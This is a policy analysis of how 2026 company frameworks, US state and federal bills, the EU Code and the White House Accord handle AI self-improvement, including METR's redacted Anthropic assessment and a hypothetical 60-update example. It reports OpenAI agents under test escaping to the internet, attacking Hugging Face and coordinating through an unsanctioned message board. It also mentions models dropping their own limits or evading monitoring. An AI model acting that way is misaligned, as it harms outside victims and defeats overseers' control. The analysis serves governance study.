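OpenAI's lower threshold has little effect. It requires "High" security controls, which OpenAI's framework already requires for any model rated High for cybersecurity or for biological and chemical weapons. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, so a High rating for self-improvement would have added nothing to the model's security requirements under the framework.

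Reaching the Critical threshold halts development whether or not OpenAI plans a release. However, OpenAI calls the speed test a "lagging indicator". In its example, a generation that once took about 20 weeks takes four. If "several months" means three, the company would have built about three generations at the new speed before the test was met. The other test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't define it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that the framework also doesn't define the safeguards that would end a halt. It points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

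Cybersecurity shows how a Critical rating works in practice. During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model found an unknown flaw in the company's own code, reached the open internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the definition might require a more severe vulnerability. OpenAI later concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, OpenAI rates both models Critical, and GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale. The sale isn't necessarily a breach, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard. But OpenAI decides when its safeguards meet that standard, and there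 is little reason to expect a halt over self-improvement to work differently.

Fortune (2025) reported that under its current framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The current framework also split up an older category called model autonomy. Self-improvement kept its thresholds, but the ability to replicate, gather resources and resist shutdown became a "research category", which has no thresholds.

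A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, may matter more legally, because the company has designated it as its framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Its tiers for loss of control describe how autonomous a model is and how well it can evade detection, and they do not include the fivefold speed test. The highest tier applies late, once monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. The document covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. California penalises a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, so the state would have trouble using that law to enforce OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical, which is in the other document. Anthropic also handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance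 documents.

### Anthropic: a threshold at twice the normal speed

In Anthropic's policy, "double the rate of progress" means two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is an 81-fold gain in a single year.

METR's central estimate was that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. In Anthropic's example, that corresponds to a gain of 9^1.9, or about 65-fold. The low end of METR's confidence interval, 1.5, gives 27-fold, and the high end gives far more than 81-fold. The conversion is only illustrative, because METR measured benchmark scores rather than compute and algorithms, but it shows that small differences in the measured speedup can greatly change the result.

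The other conditions look easier to meet. It need only be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The threshold also applies if Anthropic merely expects the doubling. But the doubling is measured against whichever is faster, the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations. If more chips and staff would have sped up progress anyway, the threshold is higher. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Anthropic had met it by December. Under the policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

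If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble, and get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. It recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry but says it can't commit to them alone. Crossing the threshold would not by itself stop development. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it keeps a significant lead.

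Anthropic made stronger commitments in its earlier policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in its first policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. That version also had a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, for models able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

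According to Anthropic's (2026) record of policy changes, the company found on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published a rewritten policy without the threshold. The official reason was a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused while others carried on. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The argument is serious, but it explains why Anthropic gave up the unconditional pause better than it explains why it dropped the earlier warning level. In the current policy, Anthropic concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

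The new policy covers internal models better than the old one did. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report, which must cover any internal model whose risks from automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. This includes, at a minimum, models the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. In Case C, the public would therefore get at least a redacted account, whereas California's law provides only a confidential summary. Another threshold covers models that could carry out sabotage, and the policy specifically mentions those that have an opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained.

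### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's lower threshold, as quoted by Pistillo, can be reached only if AI progress is accelerating substantially from historical rates. The company did not put a number on "substantially", so outsiders can't tell how much acceleration would count. Its October finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration implies that no model had reached the threshold. Since September 2025 the framework has called for a safety review before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches these thresholds, as well as before a launch.

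Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had thresholds only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. Version 2 of its successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework of 2026, also covers internal deployment, which Meta defines, as quoted by Pistillo, as models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". The model in Case C fits that definition. Because Meta did not sign the EU Code, its framework matters mostly in California, where a large developer must explain how it manages the risks of internal use even if it sets no threshold for AI research.

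### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

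In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards they are to apply.

For Case C, the useful parts of the Accord are the reference to training and the auditor, who could examine a model that never leaves the company. Neither California nor New York requires an auditor, and Illinois will do so only from 2028. But the Accord doesn't mention automated research or say what level of ability should stop a training run. An auditor could therefore confirm that the developer's monitoring works but have no basis for objecting to what the monitoring found.

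### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

The most direct limits on self-improvement in 2026 came from outside the frameworks. On 30 November Amodei published an essay that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as the sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued.

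Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Unlike almost every other rule, this one takes effect when a model would start to work on its successor. In Case C, staff would have two weeks to test the older model before it could influence the next one.

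The two-week wait is shorter than the 20 business days, or four weeks, that the EU Code treats as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations of systemic risk. The wait is also voluntary, and nothing obliges the company to act on what it finds in that time.

The value of the longer delay is hard to estimate. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz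 (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If these critics are right, the delay is valuable mostly as a precedent, because a leading developer has now postponed a major training run for safety reasons without being forced to.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that wanted to slow AI development together would face an antitrust problem. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.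 In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, most of the antitrust experts who replied opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

American law generally prohibits agreements to restrain trade, so one company's independent decision to delay, such as Anthropic's, is fairly safe. Promises that depend on rivals' actions are riskier. Anthropic's policy contains some, and the Accord, signed 11 days after the suit, commits the companies to meet regularly and set common standards. The suit may fail, since several executives can say the same thing in public without having agreed on anything. Until a court decides, the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against the coordination that Anthropic thinks safety requires.

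### The case for voluntary rules and the case against

Companies can revise their frameworks faster than legislatures can revise laws. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the EU's threshold remained the 10^25 FLOP set in the original Act. No legislature could have introduced a 14-day wait as an experiment and adjusted it a month later. Companies were also the first to define automated research in measurable terms, and a legislator writing a statutory threshold today would probably start from their definitions.

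The same freedom lets companies weaken a rule just as it starts to constrain them. The clearest example is AI R&D-4. Anthropic removed this threshold when it could no longer easily show that its models were below it. Anthropic published its reasons with the change, and a threshold written in 2025 may simply have been a poor one, so the removal doesn't prove bad faith. But Anthropic was judging the quality of a threshold that it would otherwise have had to act on.

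Competition makes independent judgement even harder. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, neither the procedure nor the warnings were enough to prevent the hacking.

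Outside review need not cause much delay. METR's assessment took eleven weeks and, even with the redactions, produced the best public evidence on whether Anthropic is near its threshold. Under the EU Code, companies still write their own tiers and can change them, but they must send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of each change and log what they changed and why. If a company removed a warning level two weeks after reporting trouble staying below it, the AI Office could demand an explanation, and since August it has been able to back such demands with fines.

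## Gradual change and what regulators can see

Most of these laws and frameworks let the developer decide when a changing model has changed enough to need another assessment, and how much of the result to show outsiders. Kwon and Casper examined both decisions in their comparison of frontier AI rules. They read four frameworks as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act together with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. For each, they asked how it would treat a powerful model that its developer uses only internally. They found the same three gaps in all four:

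- The scope is unclear. The disputes over whether the AI Act covers internal models, and over the word "extensively" in the state laws, belong here.
- Assessments happen at fixed dates, or when the company thinks a change is big enough, while the model changes continuously.
- Regulators lack information. They can't find out independently which internal models exist, what those models can do or how the company uses them.

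The comparison is a close reading of legal texts, most of which had barely begun to apply. It therefore identifies what developers could avoid but offers no evidence of how often they do.

### Sixty small updates

A company that sells access to a model has reason to keep it stable, because customers build products on a particular version and complain when it changes. Companies have no similar reason to keep an internal model stable. Staff can fine-tune it on the company's own code, connect it to other models, or copy it into several variants that develop separately. Kwon and Casper add that there may be no identifiable day when staff stopped experimenting with a model and began to rely on it.

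Suppose a developer assesses an internal model at the start of a quarter and gives it a capability score of 100. The developer then updates the model every working day for 60 days, raising the score by 0.5% each time. After n updates the score is 100 × 1.005ⁿ, so after 60 it is 134.9. The next quarterly summary is due just after the last update. The developer's own framework treats a 10% rise as material and requires a new assessment when one occurs.

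| What the company compares | Largest rise it sees | New assessments in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Each version with the previous day's | 0.5% | None |
| Each version with the last one it fully assessed | 10.5% | Three, after updates 20, 40 and 60 |
| Each version with the last one it tested at all, using a quick test every Friday | 2.5% | None |

In the first row, the model becomes 35% better without any material change. A stricter definition of "material" would hardly help, because the threshold would have to be 0.5% or less, and the company would then have to do a full assessment every day. Comparing each version with the last assessed one solves the problem at a reasonable cost, but only if "assessed" means fully assessed. Otherwise, as in the third row, a company that tests its model more often triggers the rule less often.

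Daily comparison can also fail when the company is honest. Suppose the score comes from a benchmark of 500 tasks, and the model solves 250 of them at the start. Each update adds one or two solved tasks, but chance might move the result by ten in either direction, so the company can't tell whether any particular update had an effect. After 60 updates the model solves about 337 tasks, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

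The choice of comparison also affects how soon anyone notices a dangerous ability. If the model can evade the company's monitoring once it scores 120, it gains that ability with update 37, in the eighth week. A company that compares each version with the last one it assessed would run its next full assessment three working days later. One that compares each version with the previous day's might not notice the ability until it prepares the quarterly summary nearly five weeks later, and even then only if it chooses to reassess the model.

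SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to explain how it decides that a model has changed substantially, but any of the three methods would satisfy them. The EU Code is somewhat better, because its update duty applies when something has "materially undermined" the company's case for accepting the risk. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could still dismiss each change as immaterial on its own. The wording makes this harder than they suggest, because the company made its case for a particular version, and the obvious test is whether that case still holds for the model now in use. But the company applies the test itself, and outsiders don't see the scores.

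The example is simpler than real development. Gains come unevenly, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more danger. An update that lets the model start its own training runs might matter more than the quarter's other 59 updates combined without changing the score, so a company that watches only the score could miss it. A quarter is also a long time at the current pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

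### The circular information problem

An official who suspected that a company was using the first method would have trouble finding out. Regulators normally establish that a law covers an activity, then demand information, judge whether the company complies, and enforce the law if it doesn't. For internal models, Kwon and Casper argue, the sequence breaks down at the start:

1. The law applies only if certain facts are true, for instance that training took more than 10^26 operations.
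2. Only the company knows these facts, because the model has no customers, outside testers or reviewers.
3. The regulator can demand the facts only from a company that the law covers.
4. The regulator therefore needs the facts to establish its authority, and the authority to obtain the facts.

The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is far more than California or New York can ask for. But the department would have to know which developers to approach. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer that never released its model could ignore a request, or never receive one, and Kwon and Casper think this could continue for years unless an employee spoke up.

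In the EU, the circular problem concerns legal status. The Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. The developer in Case C, whose unreleased model builds its successor, can answer that it is not the model's provider because it has never placed the model on the market. Whether this is correct depends partly on whether staff in Paris use the model and whether the model's work is essential to a product for customers. The developer holds the evidence on both points, so the Commission may need the developer's documents to establish that it has the power to demand them.

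Kwon and Casper overstate the problem when they write that internal use generates no outside signals. It is public knowledge that OpenAI and Anthropic train very large models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said publicly that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude", a remark that Kwon and Casper quote themselves. What outsiders don't know about the famous companies is which models are running, what they can do and what permissions they have. Far fewer people know what is happening at a startup that sells nothing, or at the small firm in Case D, which runs a self-improving agent on a downloaded model and which a regulator may never have heard of.

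### How far ahead the internal models are

METR estimated in early 2026 that the best internal models were, on average, about two months ahead of the best public ones. Even this short lead matters, because it is shorter than the interval between two state summaries. A company could start using a model for internal research on 5 January and put it on sale on 5 March, before the next summary is due on 31 March.

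In a later calculation covering only Anthropic, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used a chart from METR's November assessment to compare the company's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were about five points ahead on average on Anthropic's version of the combined benchmark index, a lead that doesn't convert neatly into months. The chart also dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so a small research team may have had a longer lead than the figure implies.

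Outside testing can't easily fill this gap. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues is among the most careful independent measurements of abilities relevant to AI research, but it covers public models. A company's staff may use a different configuration of a model than the one it released. Kwon and Casper note that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to edit the company's code and launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. A safety test of the public product reveals little about what the internal system could do with those permissions.

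The lead could also become permanent. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at the two companies fear some unreleased models are too dangerous to release, and that more than two dozen sources described a widening gap between AI's power and human control. Keeping such a model from the public may well be right. But the American transparency reports are due only when a model is released, and the EU Model Report only when it is placed on the market, so the models that most worry their developers could have the least paperwork.

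### The redactions in METR's assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far of an outsider seeing inside a leading developer, and it also shows how little of the evidence reaches anyone else. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

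METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to put it together. So readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have judged differently.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full text within a week or an explanation of each redaction, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026) conceded in the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne replied the same day,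 asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The committee at least knew what to ask for, because METR had been free to describe what was missing. Officials who receive a summary under SB 53 or the RAISE Act have no similar account of what it omits. Both laws require summaries of the company's assessments, but not the underlying test data, methods or incident logs, and neither provides an independent way to check the summaries.

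Two of METR's reviews suggest that checking is worthwhile. In May, METR (2026) examined the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up well before full automation.

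The other review concerned the August report, in which Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic chose the lower wording because it considered its central estimate more likely to be too high than too low. The public statement may have been true, but it didn't tell readers how close the company was to doubling its research speed, and a state official with only a summary wouldn't know either.

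### Late disclosure

As of early December 2026, there was no clear public case of a developer disclosing a serious incident months late. This only weakly suggests that such delays don't happen, because outsiders can find little evidence of an incident that stays inside a company.

In the nearest case, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had not hidden the matter, since it published its own view in August and gave METR the private report. But the public did not learn of METR's finding until the review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, and would probably not have learned of it at all without METR's access.

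The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, by OpenAI agents under test became public much faster. The agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. By 4 September the attack was widely reported, and Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was asking the minister for AI what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). This attack had a victim outside OpenAI. If the agents had broken into another part of OpenAI's own network instead, whether anyone heard of it might have depended entirely on the company.

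### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Kwon and Casper accept that models, training methods and evaluations are expensive to develop, and that information given to a government can leak through a security breach or a public records request. Anthropic defends its redactions by arguing that publishing material that would speed up other developers could worsen the race that the assessment was meant to measure.

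That is a strong argument against publication. It is weaker against confidential disclosure, as Byrne pointed out in his second letter (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). Other industries already disclose information confidentially to regulators. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies send the FDA detailed trial protocols before and during testing.

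The comparison has limits. A useful training method may fit on a page, and once a rival has read it, nobody can take it back. A regulator that held such methods would be an obvious target for spies, and would need secure facilities and expert staff that few governments have. A specialist agency would be better suited to holding them than a parliamentary committee.

But a regulator can escape the circular problem without knowing the methods. It only needs to know that a model exists, roughly how much compute went into it, who uses it and whether it can start training runs. A competitor would find some of this interesting but couldn't build the model from it, so the trade-secret objection is weaker for these facts, which establish whether a law applies, than for the detailed evidence a regulator would want afterwards.

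A valuable internal model that is kept secret from regulators may also be poorly protected against theft. Protecting it properly takes measures such as isolated networks, strict access controls and monitoring for insider threats. Kwon and Casper observe that these measures cost money and slow the work down, while competition rewards the company that puts its best model to use first. Officials who don't know about the model would be unable to notice that its security was weak.

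### Registration, whistleblowers and incident reports

Legislators anticipated part of the problem. New York's registration rule breaks the circle at its first step, and California protects some whistleblowers. Both states and the EU Code require incident reports, even for unreleased models.

Incident reports and whistleblower rules help only once something has gone wrong or someone speaks up. Kwon and Casper stress that an incident report describes the failure but leaves out the months of ordinary operation before it, so the regulator has no baseline for recognising trouble early. In the example of the 60 updates, there is no incident to report. An employee could speak up, but would first have to notice that small changes had added up, understand that this might matter legally, and accept the risk to their career. Insiders do sometimes talk, but the sources Mills quotes went to a reporter,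 and a news story about general fears gives an official little to act on.

These measures would work better together than Kwon and Casper suggest by treating them separately. Registration lets a regulator know whom to ask, a whistleblower can tell it what to ask about, and it can then get the details if it has the power to demand documents. No single office has all three. New York has registration but no whistleblower rule in its Act, while California has a whistleblower rule but no registration. The federal power to demand weights and data is still only proposed in a bill.

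*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 11 of the 20 jurisdictions had bodies that evaluate AI, but that the law attached almost no consequences to their findings. It also found that incident reports go to so many recipients that none of them has the full picture. The study was based on documents, so it does not establish whether the officials named in these laws receive the reports or act on them.

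## Proposals to ban, cap or license self-improvement

Some lawmakers want to restrict self-improvement itself, regardless of what developers report about it. Since September 2026, members of Congress have announced bills to ban it or its most extreme result, and California legislators have introduced bills to pause it or to cap the computing power companies use for it. None of these bills is law. To work, they need to cover Case C, the unreleased model that builds its successor, without prohibiting everyday coding assistants or the monthly retraining of hospital software.

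### Where to draw the line

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson separates two problems: how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This separation is useful because a law can define self-improvement broadly and still restrict only the configurations that look dangerous. Those configurations differ mainly in who proposes a change, who approves it and what it changes.

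| Activity | Who proposes the change | Who approves it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer fixes a bug in training code with a coding assistant | The engineer and the assistant | The engineer | Training code |
| AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training | The AI system | Google, after automatic scoring | Training code |
| Case A: hospital software retrains itself | A fixed schedule | An automatic test, if there is one | Weights of a narrow model |
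| Case B: a coding agent rewrites its scaffolding | The agent | The agent | Scaffolding |
| Case C: a model builds its successor | The model | Mostly the model, with staff supervising | A new general-purpose model |
| Case D: a small firm's agent improves itself | The agent | The agent | Scaffolding and weights |

A definition based on who proposes the change would cover Case C. It would also cover AlphaEvolve, and arguably any assistant that suggests a faster way to load training data.

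Most everyday definitions are based instead on whether people approve the changes. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI improving itself without human intervention. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) defines it as the point at which AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor. A ban based on who proposes changes might have outlawed much of the research that Claude was leading at Anthropic in September, while a ban based on approval would probably have affected none of it, because people supervised the work.

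Developers can also easily meet an approval requirement without meaningful review. If the model in Case C proposes 400 changes a day, one reviewer working eight hours has 72 seconds for each. The developer could truthfully say that a person had approved every change, although nobody had understood most of them.

A test based on what is being changed helps exclude harmless cases. A law limited to general-purpose models would not cover the hospital software in Case A, however often it retrained. But this test isn't enough by itself either, because people routinely change the weights and training code of general-purpose models.

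A workable definition would probably combine the three. It might apply to an AI system that chooses changes to the weights, architecture or training process of a general-purpose model and puts them into effect before a person has reviewed each one. That would cover Case C and the fine-tuning in Case D, but not the engineer, AlphaEvolve or Case A. It would also leave out Case B, although the Darwin Gödel Machine improved greatly by changing scaffolding alone. Adding scaffolding to the definition would bring in every commercial agent that writes itself a new tool. Legislators would have to accept one of these errors, or limit the law to the largest developers and worry less about the definition.

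### Khanna's ban and licences

In late September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. According to a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, relayed by Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would prohibit recursive self-improvement and stop models from altering, "on their own", their basic goals, containment or shutdown controls. Both prohibitions would stay in force until federal safeguards exist and a new agency has approved the activity.

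The part about containment and shutdown controls is the more precise of the two. It doesn't require that a system has become more capable or that anyone has been hurt. The seed improvers of Zelikman and colleagues, which dropped the limits on their own calls, come close to what it describes. If a cap on a model's computing budget counts as containment, the ban could also apply to a model that openly removes one, which California's current incident rules don't cover. But these controls are often in the scaffolding around the model, so if the final text refers only to "models", the vendor in Case B could argue that its model had not changed.

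The words "on their own" raise the approval problem again. In Case C, staff supervise the research, so the developer would say the model isn't acting on its own. A strict agency would ask what the staff actually reviewed.

The same agency would license the training and deployment of models, focusing on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A training licence has a clear advantage over most existing rules because the developer needs it before the successor model exists. It is less suited to continuous change, since a model that retrains itself every night could need a new licence each time, unless the agency licensed a range of changes in advance, much as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans.

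Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Both offences leave gaps for self-modifying systems. If the model in Case C disables its own logging, no employee has disabled it. And if "deploy" means giving outsiders access, as it does in California's SB 53, using an unauthorised model only inside the company isn't deployment. Stan reports no separate criminal penalty for training a model without a licence, though the bill could still provide a civil one.

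The ban would legally cover the small firm in Case D, but an agency designed to oversee four large companies would be unlikely to notice a violation there.

### Sanders and the ban on superintelligence

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, but a statute would need a definition that an official could test a system against.

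A ban on superintelligence itself doesn't have to specify how much help from AI is too much, and it clearly excludes ordinary coding tools and hospital software. But the model in Case C could build a series of successors, each somewhat better than the last, and the ban wouldn't apply until one was superintelligent. By then the department might have to enforce the ban against a system that could outwit it. An effective ban would need to cover steps likely to lead to superintelligence, which would again require defining self-improvement.

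Both federal proposals will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before the next one begins on 3 January 2027, and Khanna and Sanders would then have to start again.

### California's proposed moratorium

Two California bills aimed at self-improvement date from 7 December 2026, the first day of the state's new legislative session. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, set safety standards and ensure emergency shutdown plans. Focal News attributes the temporary moratorium bill to Democratic Senator Jerry McNerney. This bill is apparently SB 11, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, calls an outright moratorium.

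Focal News gives no definition, regulator or penalty for the moratorium, and without a definition its reach is uncertain. A moratorium on AI that trains its successor without human approval might stop only Case C, and the developer could restart by adding reviewers. If it covered any AI contribution to building better AI, it would halt much of the work at every large developer in the state. Ending the moratorium when safeguards exist, rather than on a fixed date that companies can wait for, would give them a reason to build the safeguards, provided somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

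### The cap and waiting period in SB 27

Senator Josh Becker, also a Democrat, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. The bill slows self-improvement instead of prohibiting it. His *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents the bill as a way to keep safety in step with rapidly growing capabilities.

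*Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed public analysis of the bill. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their long list of loopholes is stronger evidence than their praise. The bill covers any "very large frontier developer", defined as one that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months. Becker said it would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, but Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that they were not named.

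Because the test counts spending, it can reach a well-funded startup with no revenue, which SB 53 largely spares.

From 1 April 2027 such a developer would face two limits:

- A cap on the percentage of its computing power that goes to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A waiting period after the last change to a frontier model's weights. Until it ends, the company may train and test the model, serve it to customers, and use it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes.

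The bill leaves both numbers blank. News reports describe the cap as a limit on self-improvement, but on this reading it covers all frontier research, including experiments that people design. This avoids disputes over who proposed or approved a change. But a company that kept AI out of its research entirely would face the same cap as one that had handed its research over to a model.

The waiting period works surprisingly well for a model that changes continuously. Suppose the period is 60 days and the older model in Case C finishes training on 1 April. It can start work on its successor on 31 May, but if staff fine-tune it on 15 May, the period restarts and the date moves to 14 July. A model that the company updated every working day could never do such research, so the company could not avoid the rule by making many small updates. Changes to scaffolding don't restart the period, however,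 so the agent could keep rewriting its tools while it waited.

California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, according to Focal News. From July 2027, it could also slow progress in other ways or make developers devote a minimum share of computing power to safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options. These conditions protect companies against arbitrary orders but take time to meet, and Lifland and colleagues already fear that the bill would do too little and act too late.

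Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A court could order a company to comply and, for each day of each violation, fine it up to $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of its global annual revenue, whichever is greater. Even under the fixed amount, a single violation lasting thirty days could bring fines of up to $30 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The law would carry no criminal penalties.

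### Deciding which computing jobs count

A cap on research computing needs a rule for deciding which jobs count as research. The example below uses invented figures for one month of computing by a developer under a 25% cap.

| Computing job | Share | Does it count as frontier research? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run for the successor | 12% | Yes |
| Older model's experiments on training methods | 8% | Yes |
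| Serving customers | 55% | No |
| Monitoring and misuse filters | 8% | No |
| Testing the successor for dangerous abilities | 3% | No |
| Studying how the older model works, partly to improve its design | 4% | Disputed |
| Customer requests whose results the company later trains on | 3% | Disputed |
| A coding assistant that all staff use | 4% | Disputed |
| Idle chips | 3% | No |

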